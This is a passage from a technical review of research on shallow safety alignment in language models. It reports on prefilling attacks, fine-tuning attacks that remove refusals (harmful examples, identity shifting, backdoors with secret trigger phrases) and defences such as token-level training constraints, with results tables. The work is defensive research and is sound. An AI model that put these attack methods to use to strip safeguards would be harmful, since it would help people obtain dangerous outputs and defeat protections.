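Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 divides a token's probability by about 27. Standard DPO thus had a considerable effect deep in the answer, as one might expect since it trains on complete harmful answers. Prefilling still defeated it more than half the time on Qwen3-8B. Making one harmful wording unlikely may shift probability to other harmful wordings. Recovery examples avoid this problem by showing the model what to write instead.

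*ShallowDefend* instead makes use of shallowness. If a few early tokens steer the whole answer, the model can put an explicit decision there. It first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the decision when it matches the training conversation's known label, so this version needs no judge. A second version has a judge score the reply and lets the model also steer the user towards something safe.

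This method targets harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several messages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe replies across five test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the simple rule and to 92.9% with the judge. On attacks written by people, which were the hardest, the shares were only 58.5% and 71.1%. The side effects were also worse than with the other two methods, with needless refusals on XSTest rising from 10.0% to over 20%.

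Most of this protection comes from the decision step. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, the model did worse against the human-written attacks than with no defence. When they overwrote the decision, replies became safer or less safe depending on the replacement. The decision would be an obvious target for an attacker who controls the opening tokens, but the main tests don't include prefilling. They also replay fixed conversations, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

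These results don't show how the three methods rank, because the models, attacks and measures all differ. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the first tokens of its answers and switch off external checks, so the protection for such a model has to be in its weights. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 recent open-weight models from six providers and found that all of them were vulnerable to prefilling.

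A company that serves a model from its own computers has more options. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. With the marker check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a harmful opening of 500 tokens.

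## Attacks by fine-tuning, and protecting the first tokens

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. An attacker with that access can train the model to stop refusing, instead of having to steer each answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. The share rose to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each update used at most 64 examples, so six updates covered each example only three or four times.

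The researchers measured the loss and gradients at each token during fine-tuning. The loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training answer. A token with p = 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. Shallow alignment lowers the probability of a harmful answer mainly at its first few tokens, so the loss and gradients were far larger there than at later tokens. On the test requests, the fine-tuned model's predictions also differed most from the original model's at the first few tokens. A handful of updates can undo the refusals because so few predictions have to change.

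### Damage from harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data also produces large gradients at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two ordinary tasks, summarising conversations (Samsum) and writing database queries (SQL Create Context). After ten updates, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with Samsum and to 13.6% with SQL Create Context. After more than 600 updates, the shares were only 25.5% and 14.9%.

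They suggest that the cause is the stock opening that chat training teaches for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Answers in the task data start directly with the summary or the query. The model gives the missing opening a high probability, so the first updates sharply change its predictions at those positions. The change may also affect responses to harmful requests, where the same positions hold the refusal prefix.

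Later work partly supports this hypothesis. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training on a model's own answers to harmless questions did much less damage than training on human-written answers to them. This fits the hypothesis, since a model's own answers begin in its usual way, but the rest of the text is also familiar to the model, so the opening may not be the only reason for the difference. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the first five tokens of every answer did not count towards the training. The largest shifts towards unsafe behaviour were at the first few tokens, but the problem extended beyond them.

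Training settings also matter. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, reduced unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16.0% to 4.6% by adjusting settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of examples per update. They identified unsafe answers by checking for refusal phrases, which is a crude measure. They believe that large, noisy updates push the weights out of a region where safe behaviour is stable, an explanation that doesn't depend on token positions. The results from Qi and colleagues are compatible with this explanation. They trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, and its share of harmful answers stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on harmless data.

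Careful fine-tuning settings may not always be enough. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can break refusals in models that gave no harmful answers beforehand. Avoiding examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety lowered the attack success rate in one model from 83.0% to 54.2%. Such conflict therefore made the damage worse but was not necessary for it.

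### A limit on how far the first tokens can move

If fine-tuning attacks work mainly by changing the first few tokens, a limit on change at those positions should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues built such a limit into the fine-tuning objective:

L = E Σₜ [ −(2/βₜ) × ln σ( βₜ × ln rₜ ) ], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here rₜ is the training token's new probability divided by its probability under the original aligned model, and βₜ sets how tight the limit is at position t. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. As rₜ grows, σ approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches zero, so raising the token's probability further brings little benefit. With a larger βₜ, this happens at a smaller rₜ.

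The effect is easier to see in the gradient. The objective multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β).

At the start of training r is 1 everywhere, so the weight is 1 and the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If a token later becomes ten times as likely, r is 10. With β = 2 the weight is then 2/101, or about 0.02, and further learning at that position nearly stops. With β = 0.5 the weight is about 0.48, and with β = 0.1 it is about 0.89, close to ordinary fine-tuning. If the token becomes less likely than it was at the start, the weight rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2.

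Because the limit works on ratios, it mainly restrains openings that the aligned model hardly ever produces. A tenfold rise takes a harmful opening token from a probability of 0.0001 to only 0.001. A token that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, and even with β = 2 its weight never falls below 0.4. Because the weight is always positive, the objective can slow the rise in a training token's probability but never push it back down.

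Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for all later tokens. They tested these settings against three attacks. The first used the 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, taught the model to present itself as completely obedient. The third planted a backdoor, so that the model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when they contained a secret phrase. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

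| Attack | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

The models still learned ordinary tasks under constrained fine-tuning. Scores on Samsum and the SQL task, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, stayed within 1.6 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, so the constraint reduced the gain by about a quarter. The constraint did not reduce Gemma's accuracy on the same task.

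### How much the constraint contributes

The best evidence that the first tokens matter comes from changing β at those positions alone. With a weak limit (β = 0.1) at every position, fine-tuning Llama on the harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 86.2%. Tightening the limit on just the first five tokens reduced it to 4.6%. Setting β to 2 at every position reduced it further, to 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell to 2.1%, far below its score before any fine-tuning.

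The constrained runs had a second protection called warm-up, a common technique in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, here over the first ten updates. The researchers added it because the constraint has no effect until the probabilities have moved, and by then a few large updates may already have broken the refusals. The ordinary runs in the table above had no warm-up, so that comparison combines the effects of the constraint and warm-up. Further runs on Llama separate the two, again with attack success rates in percent.

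| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Warm-up cannot replace the constraint against deliberate attacks, although the constraint often needs warm-up too. But on Samsum, a harmless task, warm-up alone gave nearly all the safety gain, and the constraint alone gave almost none. On the SQL task, which is also harmless, either was enough. A customer with harmless data might therefore get most of the benefit from a standard training setting such as warm-up, as the results from Kim and colleagues also suggest.

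Qi and colleagues ran the same tests on the recovery-trained Llama model, which had learned to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised its attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The backdoor still worked 80.0% of the time. The model stayed much safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, even without warm-up, giving harmful answers 2.1% of the time after Samsum and 3.8% after the SQL task. Using the constraint on this model gave no consistent improvement over using it on the original.

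### Who can use it

The constraint works only if the defender runs the training. A provider with a fine-tuning service can impose it, because customers supply the examples and the provider chooses the objective. Someone who downloads open weights can use the ordinary objective instead, so the method does not protect open-weight models from fine-tuning attacks.

A provider can also screen the examples before training. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) finds that discarding examples flagged by a safety classifier is as effective as many defences that are more complicated, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the model's safety score on AdvBench was 79.2% when the classifier missed 3% of harmful training examples, and 56.4% when it missed 18%. A limit during training could be a second defence against the examples that get through.

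In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuning attacks that take effect after the first few tokens, so protecting those tokens cannot be a complete defence.

### Later tests and extensions

The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* concludes that constraining the first tokens is insufficient and that the paper's diagnosis was a bigger contribution than its defence. The paper's own results look better than this conclusion suggests, but tests by other researchers have been less favourable.

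An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the constraint, the attack succeeded 25.2% of the time without warm-up and 6.1% with it, close to the original figures. They omitted warm-up from most of their experiments to approximate the worst an attacker could do, which makes the constraint look weaker than it would be in a fine-tuning service, where the provider also controls the warm-up.

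Warm-up does not explain all the weaknesses they found, though. They used it throughout their experiments with Gemma-3-4B, a newer model, and 24.8% of its answers were still harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum. The constraint lowered this only to 15.8%. After fine-tuning on harmful answers from BeaverTails, a larger collection, the attack success rate was 64.5% with ordinary training and 47.7% with the constraint.

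Their own method replaces the fixed positions with a second reference model, which they make unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful answers. Let a be the probability that the aligned model gives to a training token, and b the probability that the unsafe model gives to it. With their settings, the weight on the token's ordinary gradient works out at approximately

weight ≈ min( 1, 2a / (a + b) ).

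If a and b are equal, the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. If a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the weight is about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from that token. The method can therefore block harmful material anywhere in an answer, but its effect was strongest on the early tokens of harmful answers. This supports the original diagnosis, which the method does not assume.

On BeaverTails, this method reduced Gemma's attack success rate to 8.8%. With the 100 harmful examples, it kept the rate below 4% for all three models that An and colleagues tested. It lowered scores on Samsum summaries by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Its main weakness is that the unsafe model must have learned the relevant kinds of harm. Otherwise, the two reference models will not differ on a harmful token, and training will proceed as normal.

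Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens instead of particular positions. They looked for tokens that are more probable in an aligned model than in its base model when answering harmful requests, and kept the top 50, including "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout an answer cut the base model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. During fine-tuning, their method keeps the relative probabilities of these tokens close to the aligned model's at every position.

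They compared this with the first-token constraint using 5,000 training examples, 4,500 from GSM8K and 500 harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-token constraint | Safety-token constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
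| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

The first-token constraint also prevented Qwen from learning the task. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training and 80.9% with the safety-token constraint. The first-token constraint did much worse here than Qi and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, used a different judge and listed no warm-up among their training settings.

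The choice of tokens accounts for only a small part of their method's advantage. When the experiment used news classification instead of mathematics, limiting change across the whole vocabulary left an attack success rate of 73.0% on HarmBench. Restricting the limit to the 50 safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important of them lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in predictions that the aligned model made from the answer so far, without seeing the request. This fits the prefilling results, in which an aligned model's usual predictions after a harmful opening were a poor guide to safe behaviour.
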